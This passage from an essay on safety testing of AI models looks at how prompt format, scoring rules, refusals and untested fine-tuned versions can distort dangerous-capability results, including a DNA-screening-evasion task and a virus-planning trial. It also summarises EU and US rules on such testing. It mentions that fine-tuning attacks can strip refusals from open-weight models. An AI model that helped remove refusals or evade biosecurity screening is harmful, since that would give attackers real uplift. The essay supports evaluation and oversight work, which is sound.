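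How attempts were combined mattered more. On a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, Beam averaged 27.9% and ranked eleventh. It scored 51.6% and ranked fifth when only the best of its three attempts at each sequence counted. An attacker who can recognise a good attempt would care more about the second figure. On another DNA task, Reflection excluded two of Beam's 30 attempts because they reached the time limit after repeated tool-use errors. Beam passed 82% of the remaining attempts, or 77% if the excluded ones count as failures.

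Reflection tested hacking with 50 private challenges, using its own general-purpose agent software. It describes the score as "a property of the harness as much as of the model" and expects that better software would raise it. Beam solved only nine of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the other models solved nearly all of them, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. This pattern may mean that Beam had trouble with the software or refused some tasks. Reflection had trained Beam to refuse some cybersecurity requests but gives no refusal rate for these challenges.

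The largest gap is in which versions of Beam Reflection tested. Its account of these tests describes neither a helpful-only version nor a fine-tuning attack, although anyone can download the weights and try to remove the refusals. Reflection filtered the pretraining data mainly for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and it plans more specific filters for individual harms in future models. Beam's general protection against biological misuse therefore seems to depend heavily on refusals.

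This also affects how to read a trial of 20 people without scientific training. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The ten who used a pre-launch version of Beam averaged 0.4 points, and the ten who used Kimi K3 averaged 6.6. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial was too small to establish that, and Beam may have scored lower partly because it refuses more biology requests than Kimi K3 does.

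### Is the most capable version the one tested?

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, criticizes companies for rarely testing versions specially trained for a dangerous task. At the time, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and the author found limited evidence that it had done so. OpenAI later tested versions of this kind for gpt-oss. Anthropic's list of biological and chemical tests for Mythos 5.1 includes tests of a helpful-only model but none of a version with extra training in those subjects.

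Stronger settings of the same model can also go partly untested. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, a third-party summary, OpenAI mostly judges GPT-5.5 Pro by the results for GPT-5.5 and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially affect risk. This approach assumes OpenAI can predict where the setting will matter.

One reader of the essay replied that nobody can test the most capable version before release, because outsiders will later build better scaffolds and fine-tuned models. Another answered that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those. Later improvements by outsiders are a good reason to add a safety margin, but they don't justify leaving a stronger version that the company already has out of testing.

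### Cost, secrecy and information hazards

Fine-tuning every model for every dangerous subject would be expensive. Casper and colleagues say the cost of these attacks is a particular problem for anyone evaluating the thousands of open models on hosting platforms. Anthropic sometimes skips its most laborious tests, such as trials with human participants, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment.

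*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators should require the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. To make that possible, researchers would have to document how much each test reveals and how burdensome it is. By this standard, a multiple-choice exam isn't a less burdensome substitute for a fine-tuning attack, because the two measure different things.

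The case for secrecy is stronger for some details than for others. Publishing the full questions and answers from a weapons test could help an attacker and would let future models memorise them. Reflection left several key steps out of the marking scheme for its virus trial so that the scheme wouldn't be hazardous. Bowen and colleagues accept that security can justify withholding results from the public, but they propose that companies at least publish whether a model crossed each threshold, and give the full methods and results to government bodies for checking.

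A company can still describe its format. It can report that the chat template was on, or that 5% of replies were refusals, without revealing anything about how to grow a pathogen. Reporting such details also takes almost no effort, because the testers already have them.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and carry out adversarial testing. These duties apply to open-weight models too. But the Act doesn't specify a prompt format, a scoring rule or a model version, and Bowen and colleagues point out that it doesn't itself require results from both before and after safeguards are applied.

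The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. Its second draft, which never took effect, would have required reports to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". It also called for separate tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses. Under the final Code, published in July 2025, signatories are expected to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what realistic attackers could achieve. A developer that tested only a model that refuses requests would struggle to meet that standard, but the Code leaves the choice of prompt format largely to the developer.

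Tse and colleagues explain that under EU rules, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk can also become its legal "provider" and take on duties of their own. Malicious fine-tuners won't comply with these duties, though a company that adapts an open model might.

In the United States, guidance from the standards institute NIST is voluntary. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but it didn't explicitly require test results with and without safeguards.

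Tse and colleagues make the most specific demands, in a framework for open-weight models that has no legal force. They describe testing a maliciously fine-tuned version as "a necessary step for open-weight release". They also call for auditors to have full access to the weights, and for developers to retest affected parts of a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. They say model cards should disclose whether extended reasoning was on. Reflection's comparison of Beam with 12 other open models fits the framework's advice to measure added risk against what is already available, but the capability tests Reflection describes in its published account don't meet the requirement for a worst-case test.

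### What a report should state

To judge whether format has confounded a score, a reader needs to know:

- which checkpoint produced that particular score, how it differs from the released model, and whether any outside filters were on
- the wording of the prompt, or its structure if the wording is hazardous, including any solved examples, system message, chat template and reasoning setting
- the scoring rule, and how many replies the software couldn't read
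- how many replies were refusals or came back empty, and how the score counts them
- the tools, the limits on tokens and time, and any runs that the testers excluded
- the number of questions and attempts, whether the score is an average or a maximum, and how the testers chose the format
- what fine-tuning the testers did, on what kind of data and for how long
- any change to the test since the last report, with at least one older model's score under both versions
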